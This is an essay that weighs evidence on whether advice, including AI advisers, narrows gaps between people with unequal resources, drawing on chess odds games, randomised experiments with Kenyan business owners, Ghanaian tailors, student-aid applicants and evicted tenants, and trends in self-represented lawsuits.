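In late November 2025, 19 strong players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play Leela Chess Zero, a free neural-network engine. In 31 of the games, Leela started without one of its two rooks, the most valuable pieces after the queen. It won 18 of these games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. A human starting with all the pieces would need a rating of about 2321 to do as well. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, and earned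 prize money for wins and draws. Leela played at blitz speed, which allows only a few minutes for a whole game, and handled up to 12 games at once on a home computer with a single graphics card.

Players had to play almost perfectly to beat Leela. Lichess scores accuracy by how closely the quality of a player's moves matches that of an engine's, and nobody won with a score below 97%. Some lost with scores above 90%. Leela kept the positions complicated until its opponents overlooked something. Most of the rook-odds players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings, so the result may understate Leela's strength, though the sample is small and comes from one day.

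More time helps the side with more material. In blitz games since February 2025, Leela without a rook has scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against grandmasters from the world's top 50, whose ratings averaged 2714. That corresponds to a rating of 2909, almost 600 points above its result in the slow games in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports another series of blitz games, in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, won the prize for a positive score over 30 games, and several other grandmasters failed.

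People differ in more than strength, so games between engines are useful evidence too. Blass (2021), in *Komodo-Dragon-2 vs Stockfish 14 at knight odss*, discusses matches that the programmer Ed Schröder ran between a top engine, Komodo, and three groups of weaker engines. With all its pieces, an engine rated 3500 should score about 99% against opponents rated 2700. The table gives Komodo's percentage score when it started a piece down.

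| Komodo starts without | Opponents rated 2300 | Opponents rated 2500 | Opponents rated 2700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 89.9 | 73.8 | 55.6 |
| A rook | 73.2 | 52.9 | 25.5 |
| Its queen | 9.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 |

Komodo's superior judgement makes up for a missing rook against the weakest group, roughly balances it against the middle group and falls short against the strongest. It does not make up for a missing queen against any group. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on Komodo and on the Leela odds games, calculated that Komodo without a rook played like an engine rated about 2520. If that rating held against opponents as strong as the full Komodo, at around 3500, Komodo without a rook would score about one point in every 280 games. This applies the rating formula well beyond the tested range, and the games were very fast, but few chess players would dispute that a rook is decisive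 between two equally good engines.

A person needs some skill to benefit from extra pieces. With a rating of about 1100, titotal won nine of ten games against Stockfish when Stockfish started without its queen, by avoiding big mistakes and exchanging pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth 9 and a knight or bishop 3, titotal started with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%. Exchanging all the knights and bishops made the count 27 to 18, a lead of 50%, and left Stockfish with fewer pieces for setting traps. But when Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before getting a draw, and needed about 30 more games to win one.

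Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player close to international master, the title below grandmaster. He estimates perhaps 600 for someone rated 1800, and only about 50 for an average eight-year-old, because children that age keep losing pieces by accident. These are a coach's impressions, but if they also hold between players of equal skill, an eight-year-old who starts without a knight would still score about 43% against another eight-year-old, while a master without a knight would score about 0.3% against another master. If both children consult Stockfish on every move, they have equal advice and play far better than any master, but the child without the knight goes from a nearly even game to an almost hopeless one.

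If only the child without the knight could use the engine, that child would win nearly every game. So advice can outweigh a large material disadvantage when only the weaker side has it, but can make the same disadvantage decisive when both sides have it. This is because the weaker side depends on the opponent's mistakes. In Jerusalem, Leela won by creating positions in which strong players eventually went wrong. Those positions would have been much less dangerous to a player who was also using an engine.

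The best adviser for an even contest is also not necessarily the best for somebody who starts behind. In Schröder's matches, Stockfish did worse than Komodo at every handicap. Playing without a queen against opponents rated 2300, Stockfish scored 0.5% and Komodo 9.4%. Kaufman explained that Komodo's developers train it partly on positions with missing pieces. The Leela project uses special networks for handicap games, and estimates that a person now needs to be almost an international master to break even in blitz against Leela without its queen. Titotal's easy wins against Stockfish therefore seem partly due to Stockfish being poorly suited to handicap games. People with few resources might gain more from an adviser that specialises in winning from behind, but that advantage, too, would shrink if their opponents could ask the same adviser what to expect.

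### Training partners, teams and hardware

Before players could ask an engine for the best move, they could play against a chess computer, and there is good evidence about who gained from that. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, studied tournament games from 1970 to 2000 by players in Western Europe and the Soviet Union or its successor states. Companies began selling chess computers in Western Europe in 1977. In the Soviet Union they were practically unavailable until 1989, partly because of a Western embargo on electronics. This let the researchers compare the two groups before either had the machines, while only one had them, and after both did.

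The two groups developed similarly before 1977. Western players then pulled ahead, and after 1989 the groups converged again. On average, access to chess computers had a small effect of about 11 Elo points, which makes a player about 3% more likely to beat a previously equal opponent. The effect on players who used the machines was probably larger, because the researchers knew only whether the machines were sold in a player's region, not whether the player had one. Their data on the quality of individual moves suggested the same pattern but were too imprecise to be conclusive.

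The gains went mainly to players who were weaker than the best computer of the time. Differences in skill grew in both regions during the 1980s, but much less in the West. The gains were also larger in countries with few chess events per player, where good opponents were harder to find, as one would expect if the computers replaced scarce human training partners. They were an imperfect replacement, since players with access to them were worse at exploiting an opponent's blunders, perhaps because they had practised against machines that rarely blundered as humans do.

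Gaessler and Piezunka measured the effect of having a chess computer to practice against, at a time when the best machines were weaker than the best people and only one region could buy them. Elite players today can all use the same engines, but they differ in how many assistants they can hire and how much computing power they can rent. It is much harder to establish whether these resources give players an edge, because no comparable study separates the effect of resources from that of talent, and teams have good reasons to keep their preparation secret.

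The public evidence comes from individual games. Gukesh Dommaraju is defending the world title against Javokhir Sindarov in a 14-game match in Geneva. In the first game, Sindarov caused real problems with a prepared new idea in a well-known ending, and Gukesh spent a lot of time avoiding traps before reaching a draw, according to Slovenske novice's *Za uvod bojevit remi, napoveduje se zanimiv dvoboj za naslov svetovnega prvaka* (2026). Good preparation can thus use up an opponent's clock time even if it does not win the game. But the ninth game was decided by mistakes that both players made in severe time trouble, according to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 9* (2026). Gukesh was then two points behind. Neither game shows how much of either player's preparation came from a larger team or faster computers rather than their own work.

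Team size was not the only thing that mattered, however. Soon after Edwards beat Lobanov with his surprising bishop move, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played something else, although the game was already in the ICCF's public archive. Edwards, who regards Anand as the best-prepared player in any sport, took this as a rare lapse in preparation. Anand may have known the move and preferred another, but a retired amateur with home computers had still found a winning idea that elite teams had apparently not used.

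Elite preparation matters because players at the board cannot consult anyone. They have to remember the advice, or work out good moves themselves once the game leaves their preparation. This is why free engines have not made ordinary players the equals of grandmasters, even though everyone can look up the best moves the evening after a game. In correspondence chess, players can act on each piece of advice immediately, just by entering a move.

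### What the chessboard leaves out

Acting on advice is rarely that easy outside chess. The tenant, for example, has to take unpaid time off for the hearing. Chess also fixes the resources and rules in advance. People elsewhere can sometimes borrow resources, recruit allies from the other side or get the rules changed, but a player without a rook can't. titotal points out that the real world has secret information, new technology and betrayal, which give more scope for cleverness. Good advice could therefore help the weaker side more than it does in chess, although richer opponents would also have more of these options.

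Many disputes also have no exact equivalent of a draw. A draw gives both chess players half a point, but if neither tenant nor landlord wins a dispute over a leak, the tenant goes on living with it.

Finally, chess players start every game with the same 16 pieces. A winner usually carries forward at most a higher rating and the right to enter better events, as when the ICCF invited Edwards to the next final two days after his victory. If the winner of each game could keep a captured rook for the next one, a single early win would be worth far more, and engines would help the winner keep the lead. Wealth works more like this, because a company that wins a dispute with one tenant can spend the proceeds on its dispute with the next.

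## Small businesses given advice, money or both

Small-business owners, unlike chess players, often have to pay to carry out the advice they get. Researchers have randomly assigned owners to receive advice, money or both, and then asked what the businesses earned.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

In 2023, five researchers from Berkeley and Harvard gave several hundred business owners in Kenya an AI adviser (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*). They recruited owners through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI, and kept only those who completed three surveys before the experiment began. The remaining 640 ran food stalls, clothes shops, poultry farms, cybercafes and similar businesses. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Monthly profits ranged from about 2,650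 Kenyan shillings ($15) near the bottom to 55,000 ($340) near the top.

The researchers chose 322 owners at random to get free, unlimited use of an assistant built on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Owners reached it through WhatsApp, which nearly 90% of Kenyans use. Its instructions were to act as a mentor to "Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources", to answer each question with three to five easy steps, and to avoid costly or high-tech solutions, so the advice already made some allowance for a lack of money. An owner could type the number of a step to get more detail about it.

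The other 318 owners got links to free business guides from the International Labour Organization. The researchers chose these guides partly because earlier experiments had found that owners rarely read them. Both groups would feel they had received help, so neither would have more reason than the other to exaggerate its results. Only one of the 640 owners later mentioned the guides.

Owners in either group could also use ChatGPT on their own. In surveys before the experiment, 36% said they used it at least once a week, but the researchers later wrote that 80% had never used such a tool. If the 36% figure is right, some of the comparison group had AI advice too, which would make the assistant's effects look smaller than they were.

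The researchers measured performance by surveying owners four times in the two months after the assistant became available, asking for profits and revenue over the past week and the past month. They capped extreme answers and combined these four figures into one index. The index relies on owners' own reports, but the researchers had no other way to get the figures, and 97% of owners answered all four surveys.

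### The stronger half gained and the weaker half lost

On average, the assistant made no difference that the researchers could detect. In the group with the assistant, mean monthly profit went from 19,010 to 25,987 shillings, and in the other group from 20,097 to 25,699. The index was 0.05 standard deviations higher with the assistant, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. (A standard deviation measures how widely the businesses differ from one another.)

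The researchers had planned in advance to compare owners who started above and below the median. Among those below it, owners with the assistant did 0.09 standard deviations worse than similar owners without it, while among those above it, they did 0.19 better. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version that Management Science accepted, reports these effects as a loss of nearly 10% for the weaker owners and a gain of possibly over 15% for the stronger ones. The evidence for the gain is weaker, because its confidence interval just includes zero. The difference between the groups remained statistically significant after Otis and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they had run.

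If both estimates are right, the assistant raised the ratio between the stronger and weaker halves' results by about a quarter and left the weaker half worse off. The formula for the value of information rules out such a loss because it assumes that people know how far to trust the advice they get. An owner who mistakes a poor suggestion for a good one can end up worse off than with no adviser.

### Harder questions or worse choices

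Otis and colleagues changed their minds about why the weaker owners did worse. In a February 2024 draft, they argued that these owners had asked about harder problems. They used a program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers to check whether each question was closer to one from a business in serious trouble or one from a business doing well. Near the troubled end, an owner wrote that low demand was driving a shop into bankruptcy, while an owner near the other end had 20,000 shillings to spend on expanding and asked what to consider first. They added that hard problems often need money or something else that an adviser cannot provide.

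On that account, a shortage of resources could explain much of the result. An adviser has more options to recommend to an owner with 20,000 shillings than to one close to bankruptcy. But the evidence was weak, because the weaker half's questions were only about a fifth of a standard deviation more troubled on average, and the difference between owners was not statistically significant.

In a revised version, Otis and colleagues dropped this explanation. The two halves had sent similar numbers of questions, of similar length and on similar topics. A program trained to guess from an owner's questions which half the owner belonged to was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. It did no better with the assistant's answers. The average owner with access had received about two dozen suggestions, and the researchers now thought the results depended on which ones the owner carried out.

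The researchers looked for patterns in how owners described the changes they had made to their businesses. Among the weaker owners, the assistant raised the share who mentioned discounts or advertising by about 12 percentage points. The stronger owners who had the assistant were more likely to credit it and used about 20% more rare words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which the researchers took as a sign of changes specific to the business. For example, a cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash introduced a new detergent and sold cold drinks to waiting customers. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an April 2026 article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, concludes that the assistant amplified the owners' own judgement. The published paper gives the same explanation.

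Discounts and advertising can't be bad for every business, though they may be bad for one with thin margins. In the published appendix, Otis and colleagues report that, among owners without the assistant, 41% of the weaker ones and 55% of the stronger ones mentioned discounts or advertising. With the assistant, the weaker owners' share rose to about 53%, close to that of the stronger owners without it.

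Suppose a shop buys an item for 80 and sells it for 100. If the owner cuts the price to 90, the profit per item falls from 20 to 10, and the shop has to sell twice as many to earn the same. A rival who buys in bulk at 60 sees the profit fall from 40 to 30 and has to sell only a third more. The same discount might help one shop and ruin the other. Good judgement would keep the first owner from trying it, but the second owner can try it safely because they have the money to buy in bulk.

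Two conversations that the researchers printed in full show how owners dealt with such limits. A milk seller from the weaker half had lost customers after passing on a supplier's price rise, and asked what else to sell. The assistant listed five kinds of product. The seller chose dairy products such as cheese and yoghurt, but could not find a reliable supplier, and customers did not like the new products. When the seller reported that yoghurt had failed, the assistant suggested making cheese, among other things. The other owner, from the stronger half, ran a fast-food place beside a minibus terminus. This owner objected that new dishes would raise prices for customers on low incomes, and that joining community events might take a lot of capital. Because the owner had explained these limits, the assistant suggested cheaper, more suitable options, such as paper punch cards for regular customers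 and dishes made from affordable local ingredients.

The Kenyan experiment shows that people can make unequal use of equal advice. It does not show that a shortage of capital caused the difference, because the researchers varied only access to the assistant. Owners who started below the median probably had less money on average, but they may also have had less skill, worse locations or a few bad months. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most* points out that firms in poorer countries often have fewer resources to absorb mistakes. This also makes the effects of judgement and money hard to separate, because an owner with enough money to fail three times before succeeding needs less judgement than one without enough to fail once.

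A superhuman adviser would presumably narrow this gap. GPT-4 offered a list and left the choice to the owner, and it had only the information the owner typed. A much better adviser would ask for the accounts, work out the margin and advise the first shop in the example against a discount. It would replace the owner's judgement, which GPT-4 only amplified, but it could not supply the milk seller with cold storage.

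The experiment also differs from equal access because only some owners had the assistant, and they were spread across Kenya, so they seldom competed with each other. The fast-food owner asked how to get ahead of several similar places at the same terminus. If the owners of those places had asked too, they might all have introduced punch cards and gained no advantage over each other. The 2024 draft also notes that results may change once competitors use AI.

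In-person training programmes raise profits by about 10% on average, according to a review the draft cites, but most training programmes cost hundreds of dollars per owner. The assistant cost a few dollars per owner, so even a modest average gain would have been good value. The experiment was too small to rule out such a gain.

### Adding money to the advice

Researchers have to vary both advice and money to find out whether a lack of money stops people from using advice. De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff (2014) did this in *Business training and female enterprise start-up, growth, and dynamics*, which studied women in Sri Lankan cities who either ran very small businesses or had no job but wanted to start a business. Some of the women took Start-and-Improve Your Business, a widely used training course, some got the course and a cash grant, and some got neither. The researchers followed them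 for two years.

For women who already had businesses, the course alone changed how they ran them but did not raise their profits. The course and grant together raised profits strongly in the first eight months, but the gain had disappeared by the second year. For women who wanted to start a business, the course helped them open sooner, but by the end of the study they were no more likely to own one than women who had not taken it.

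The early gain fits the idea that advice needs money to work. However, no group in this experiment got the grant without the course, so the grant alone may have caused the whole gain. *Consulting and Capital Experiments with Microenterprise Tailors in Ghana* (Karlan, Knight and Udry, 2014) describes an earlier experiment in which the same three economists gave small firms grants without training, and profits rose by 20% to 37% of their starting level.

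Karlan and colleagues tested business advice and cash grants on 160 tailors and seamstresses in Accra between 2008 and 2011. None had more than five employees and apprentices, and about a third worked alone. One group got a year of advice from consultants at the large international firm Ernst & Young, another got a grant of 200 cedis (about $133), a third got both, and a fourth got neither. The grant roughly doubled the cash an average tailor had to invest. The consultants visited the shops for half an hour to an hour at a time, and taught record keeping first, then pricing, customer service and managing staff. They gave each tailor about ten hours of advice on average. At their normal rate of $75 an hour, that would have cost $750, more than five times the grant.

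The tailors took the advice. Only 17% kept written records at the start, but six months into the programme 63% of those with a consultant did. Those who got the grant also invested most of it at first. Neither change raised their incomes.

| What the tailors got | Number of tailors | Monthly income compared with tailors who got neither, average of all later surveys | Same comparison, December 2010 |
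|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 41 | 1 cedi more | no clear difference |
| Grant | 36 | 45 cedis less | 75 cedis less |
| Both | 36 | 23 cedis less | 98 cedis less |

The tailors who got neither earned an average of 146 cedis a month over the later surveys, so these are large losses. But the estimates are imprecise, because the groups were small and tailors' incomes vary a lot. The average loss of 23 cedis for the combined group could easily be due to chance, and for consulting alone the researchers could not exclude a gain of up to 28%. Still, if only a lack of money had stopped tailors from profiting from good advice, those who got both should have done best, and they did not.

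The changes did not last. A year after the consultants left, the share of advised tailors who kept records had fallen from 63% to 28%, and the grant recipients were no longer investing more than the others. Karlan and colleagues think the tailors were experimenting. In their theory, nobody knows in advance whether a particular tailor can run a larger or more formal business. Advice and money let tailors find out, and most learn that they can't, so average profits fall until those tailors return to their old ways. Their earlier paper, *Hoping to Win, Expected to Lose*, compared this theory with 19 other experiments and found mixed support.

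A few tailors did very well. The researchers describe two women who got the same consulting and the same grant. "Jess" sewed in a wooden kiosk and owned equipment and materials worth 765 cedis. She carried everything home each night because she couldn't afford a 25-cedi padlock, having spent her working capital on caring for her sick mother. "Sarah" had studied fashion at a polytechnic, owned several machines and had capital worth 2,730 cedis. Sarah put the grant towards a new shop, began sewing clothes to sell from stock and hired a second employee. Jess spent the grant on fabric and still had no padlock at the end, by which time her mother had died and she was hardly working. In two years Sarah's monthly profit rose from 90 to 333 cedis and Jess's from 30 to 80, so Sarah went from earning 3 times as much as Jess to about 4 times as much.

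Two women are too few to generalize from, and Sarah had more skill as well as more capital. Still, Jess's story suggests that a single grant is a poor test of what resources can do. Her mother's illness took up her time as well as her money, and a consultant could not replace either. The grant may also have been too small. It was enough for a mechanical sewing machine, but an electric industrial one cost 300 to 600 cedis. If tailors earn much more only once they can buy an industrial machine, a smaller grant might have little effect.

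Karlan and colleagues also mention two studies, in Mexico and India, in which individual consulting greatly helped firms much larger than a tailor's shop. This fits the idea that advice multiplies what a firm already has, though the firms also differed in many other ways and received different advice.

The most recent evidence comes from a randomised experiment on start-ups. *Field Experiment on 515 Startups Shows AI Adoption Boosts Revenue 1.9x* (Smith, 2026) reports that founders who were shown examples of how companies use AI went on to use it 44% more than the others. Their firms also earned 1.9 times as much revenue and needed 39% less capital. The article is partly AI-generated, so the figures deserve some caution. If they hold, the lower need for capital is the best sign so far that information can make up for missing money. But the founders learned how to use AI that does work for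 them, which goes beyond advice. They also presumably had more education and better access to investors than a tailor in Accra, and the results do not show whether the poorest start-ups gained as much as the richest.

### Jobs in which the employer supplies the rest

The Kenyan results surprised the researchers because most earlier experiments with AI had produced the opposite pattern. In the call-centre study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, for example, novices gained most from a tool that suggested replies while agents chatted with customers. The tool had learned from records of past conversations, and in effect it passed on what the best agents did. Agents with two months' experience and the tool performed about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

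In a 2023 study, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases and short reports, and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those who could use it took 40% less time and produced work that graders rated 18% better. The gap between stronger and weaker writers also shrank.

Otis and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much choice people had. In the earlier experiments, someone else set the task, and the AI's suggestions for it were mostly good or mostly bad. Business owners had to decide which problem to work on and then choose among suggestions of very different quality.

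The more important difference for the question of resources is that the call centre's owners supplied the customers, the product, the computers and the wages, so a novice lacked only skill. The tool supplied that, so the gap closed. To carry out a suggestion, the agent only had to send it. If it was poor, the agent lost a few minutes and the company bore the rest of the loss. The milk seller had to find the supplier, buy the yoghurt, keep it cold and absorb the loss when nobody wanted it. Noy and Zhang's participants were in an even simpler position than the agents, because they were finished once they had handed in the text.

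The workplace studies are good evidence that advice can close a gap when skill is the only thing missing, but they cannot show what happens to people who also lack other resources. Even among employees, advice does not always close the gap. The paper on the Kenyan experiment cites evidence that the most experienced engineers at Google gain the most from AI coding tools.

A smaller gap between employees also doesn't determine how the employees and the company share the gains from the tool. Before the tool was introduced, an experienced agent had a skill that the company could not quickly replace, which helped when asking for a raise. Once a novice with the tool can do nearly the same work, the company needs the experienced agent less. By Teece's reasoning, most of the gain should then go to the company, which has the customers and the records of past conversations. Novices might still earn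 more than before if the company shares some of the gain or if other employers compete for them. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond measured how many problems the agents solved, which is little evidence of how the agents and the company divided the proceeds.

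## Tenants and student-aid applicants: advice compared with someone to act

Call-centre agents needed only skill because their employer supplied everything else. People dealing with a court or a government office usually have to fill in the forms, meet the deadlines and turn up themselves. Several randomised experiments have compared telling people how to do this with doing part of it for them.

### Help with a student-aid form

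American students who want federal grants or loans must submit a long form, the Free Application for Federal Student Aid, which asks for many details that their families have already put on a tax return. Bettinger, Long and colleagues (2012) tested two kinds of help with the form in *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions*. The experiment covered 26,162 people in 156 offices of the tax-preparation company H&R Block in Ohio and North Carolina, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

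Tax preparers helped one group of families with the aid form right after finishing their tax returns. Software copied what it could from the return, the preparer asked the remaining questions, and the company offered to submit the form. These families also learned how much aid they could expect and what nearby colleges would cost. A second group got the same personalised figures and encouragement to apply, but had to fill in the form themselves. A third group got neither kind of help.

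High-school seniors whose parents got help with the form were about 8 percentage points more likely to enrol in college. Within three years, 36% of them had completed two years of college, compared with 28% of those whose parents got no help. Information alone did not improve enrolment or any other outcome that Bettinger and colleagues measured. It did not even have a significant effect on how many families sent in the form, according to an earlier version of the paper, *The Role of Simplification and Information in College Decisions* (2009).

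The help cost about $88 per participant. That came to $1,100 for each additional student who enrolled while still dependent on their parents and, according to J-PAL, $5,833 for each additional older, independent student. Those figures imply that the help got about one in 13 of the dependent students into college, but only one in 66 of the independent ones, who presumably had jobs and children that completing a form did not help with.

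Both groups of families had the same estimate of the aid they could get, so the difference between them came from the preparer's few minutes of work. The preparer already had the tax figures and completed the form while the family was there, so no one could put it off. A superhuman adviser would do better than a printed estimate because it could explain each question and remind the family of the deadline. Some of the families who got only information would probably have applied with such advice. But they would still have had to start the form themselves, and the experiment suggests that many people do not, even with thousands of dollars at stake.

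Nobody was trying to stop these families from getting aid. In an eviction case, the tenant has an opponent.

### Two eviction experiments in Massachusetts

Poor defendants in serious criminal cases in the United States have a right to a free lawyer, but tenants facing eviction generally do not. Legal aid organisations have too few lawyers to represent everyone, so they often give many people a little help, such as a class or an hour with a lawyer, and leave them to handle the rest. In 2008 a Boston Bar Association task force called for pilot projects to show what full representation would achieve. In two of the pilots, researchers chose at random who would be offered a lawyer.

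The first study took place in a district court, which hears many kinds of case. Legal aid lawyers helped almost all the tenants write an answer to the landlord's claim and a request for the landlord's evidence. Some of the tenants, chosen at random, were then offered a lawyer for the whole case. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) reports that about two-thirds of the tenants offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. In disputes mainly about money, those offered a lawyer gained an average of 9.4 months' rent in payments and cancelled debts, compared with 1.9 months' rent for the others.

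The second experiment, mostly in a specialised housing court, found no such difference. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) describes 184 households, which all began with a class of 60 to 90 minutes or a meeting with a lawyer. The researchers assigned 85 of them to an offer of full representation and referred the other 99 to a "lawyer for the day", who would help them negotiate in the court's hallway and in mediation but would not file motions or speak for them before the judge. Households in the first group received about 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time on average, and those in the second about 1.7. The researchers had expected the extra time to keep more people in their homes and save them money, but they found no clear effect on these or any other outcomes.

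The two results do not strictly conflict, because households in the housing court's comparison group could get a free lawyer for the part of the case that mattered most, though only about 56% of those whose cases reached court used one. With 184 households, the experiment could also have missed a small or moderate effect. Still, the two groups had similar averages on almost every measure, so bad luck with a small sample is not an obvious explanation.

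Greiner and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the housing court worked. Almost no case came before the judge until the parties had met with a Housing Specialist, a court employee who investigated the facts, suggested terms and predicted how the judge would rule. If that failed, the judge usually pressed them to settle. Of 137 cases that went to court, only seven had a hearing with evidence. A lawyer's main threat in a negotiation is to go to trial and win, and this court made trials so rare that the threat may have had little effect. The researchers found a precedent in a 1972 study of juvenile courts, also randomised. In one court, the offer of a lawyer cut the share of children found delinquent from 56% to 40%. In another it made no difference, apparently because the judges ran informal proceedings and discouraged lawyers from insisting on their clients' rights.

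The lawyers also behaved differently. In slides comparing the two eviction studies, Greiner and colleagues call the district court lawyers' style "aggressive, confrontational, scary" and the housing court lawyers' style "facilitative, deal-brokering". The district court programme sought out individual tenants early and chose those it thought a lawyer could help, whereas the housing court programme waited for people to call and screened them very little. J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States* adds that the lawyers for the day may have been good. All these explanations are plausible, but nobody assigned tenants to courts at random, so the experiments cannot show which is right.

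On balance, evidence from elsewhere suggests that lawyers make a difference. New York City has since begun providing many more tenants with lawyers, and *How a program in NYC made a 'huge difference' for poor tenants* (2022) reports that the lawyers had an important positive effect. The evidence for help with paperwork alone is weaker. According to LegalAidResearch, a non-randomised study in a California court, where every tenant got help drafting an answer to the landlord's claim, found that this help had no measurable effect on how the cases ended.

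The district court result is the best evidence that having someone to act can matter more than being told what to do, but it overstates the difference for anyone with a superhuman adviser. A lawyer who spends 12 hours on a case also learns more about it than a tenant can learn in a class, and some of the gain must have come from that knowledge. Some legal tactics also need little more than knowledge. In Massachusetts at the time, a tenant who requested the landlord's evidence within a week of the complaint automatically got the trial postponed by two weeks. Anyone who knew the rule could use the extra time to find another flat or strengthen their case.

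The rest of what the lawyer did is harder to replace with advice. The lawyer spent hours that a tenant with a job would have had to take from work, and chased the landlord for documents when the tenant might have given up. Courts also let lawyers speak for other people, which they generally do not allow friends or computer programs to do. Most importantly, a landlord who refuses a fair settlement can expect a trial if the tenant has a lawyer, but can reasonably hope that a tenant without one will miss a hearing.

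### Why landlords have an advantage beyond knowing the rules

Marc Galanter's 1974 article *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* is perhaps the most influential in the study of law and society, according to Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead*. Galanter divided the people who use courts into "one-shotters", who go rarely, and "repeat players", who go often. A tenant facing eviction is usually a one-shotter, while a large landlord, lender or insurance company is a repeat player, which gives it several advantages in every case.

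Some of these advantages are knowledge. Repeat players know the rules, have seen similar cases and can consult specialists cheaply because they spread the cost over many cases. A superhuman adviser would give the tenant most of this.

Other advantages come from the repeat player's position. A landlord writes the lease and can decide what records to keep before any dispute begins, while a tenant typically asks for advice only after something has gone wrong. The landlord's lawyer knows the court's clerks from dealing with them every week. A company's threats to fight are also more believable than those of a tenant who will never be in court again, because the company has a reputation to protect and other tenants will hear if it gives in.

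Repeat players can also accept losses that one-shotters cannot risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 tenants each have a 5,000 claim against the same landlord, with an even chance of winning and no legal costs. Each claim is worth 2,500 on average. The landlord offers each tenant 1,500. The adviser correctly tells them that the offer is too low, but a tenant who needs 1,500 for a deposit next week may sensibly take it anyway. If all 100 accept, the landlord pays 150,000 instead of the 250,000 it could expect to pay in court. The landlord can act on the average value of a claim because its wins and losses even out over 100 cases.

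Galanter also argued that repeat players can influence the rules themselves. A landlord can settle the cases it might lose and take the others to judgment, so that the precedents tend to favour landlords. It can also lobby the legislature. An individual tenant has little reason to refuse a decent settlement to set a precedent that would help only future tenants. Advicenow's *Why the "haves" come out ahead* explains that the remedy Galanter considered was for one-shotters to act together. In the example, an association of the 100 tenants could pool their claims, refuse the offer and share whatever the court awarded. The adviser could recommend this to every tenant, but someone would still have to collect the signatures and hold the group together when the landlord offered a few members 2,000 each.

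Repeat players and the rich are not always the same people. *'To Have and Have Not'*, a study of historical court records, confirms that frequent litigants tended to be wealthier, but a rich family may go to court once in a lifetime, while a small debt collector may go every day. *A Classic at 25*, a reassessment of Galanter's article, raises the more basic objection that success in court has relatively little to do with the power of the "haves" or why they do well in life. If so, making tenants and landlords equal in court would still leave landlords with most of their advantage, which comes from owning the flats.

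### Suing with an AI assistant

Since 2022, people without lawyers have been able to ask AI systems for legal advice and have them write court documents. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, counted the federal civil cases in which a party had no lawyer, leaving out cases brought by prisoners. These made up roughly 11% of civil cases for about two decades and reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. Their number rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number of cases in which both sides had lawyers hardly changed.

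Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs. Those without lawyers brought about twice as many cases as before, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. The increase was also concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where most of the early work is writing a clear account of what happened. The number of cases in areas that require long expert work, such as patents, barely changed. When Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on a sample of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, it flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

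AI may not be the only cause. Tashea, quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, points to rising consumer debt and notes that filings by people without lawyers also grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the time of the Great Recession. But the recent growth is several times larger. In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) compared ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions in the same districts and found that self-representation had risen by 6.6 percentage points more in the ordinary cases, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend. Prisoners presumably have much less access to AI, but they are also less exposed to credit-card debt, so debt could still explain part of the difference.

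Zhang and colleagues explain the growth with a simple model in which a person with a legal claim picks the best of three options:

- hire a lawyer, worth π_L·v − p
- go to court alone, worth π_S·v − (1 − a)·d
- drop the claim, worth 0

Suppose winning a claim is worth v = 3,000. A lawyer charges p = 2,500 and wins with probability π_L = 0.7. A person without a lawyer wins with probability π_S = 0.3 and spends evenings worth d = 1,200 writing the documents. Hiring the lawyer would leave the person 400 worse off on average, and going alone would leave them 300 worse off, so they drop the claim. If AI removes three-quarters of the writing cost (a = 0.75), going alone would leave them 600 better off on average, so they sue.

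That person is better off, but their chance of winning is still three in ten. If the claim is worth 20,000, hiring the lawyer is still the better choice after AI, at 11,500 against 5,700. The model assumes that anyone can find the 2,500 for a lawyer. Somebody who can't would be left with the option worth 5,700, so AI would narrow the gap between them and a richer neighbour but not close it.

### Better-looking documents, no more wins

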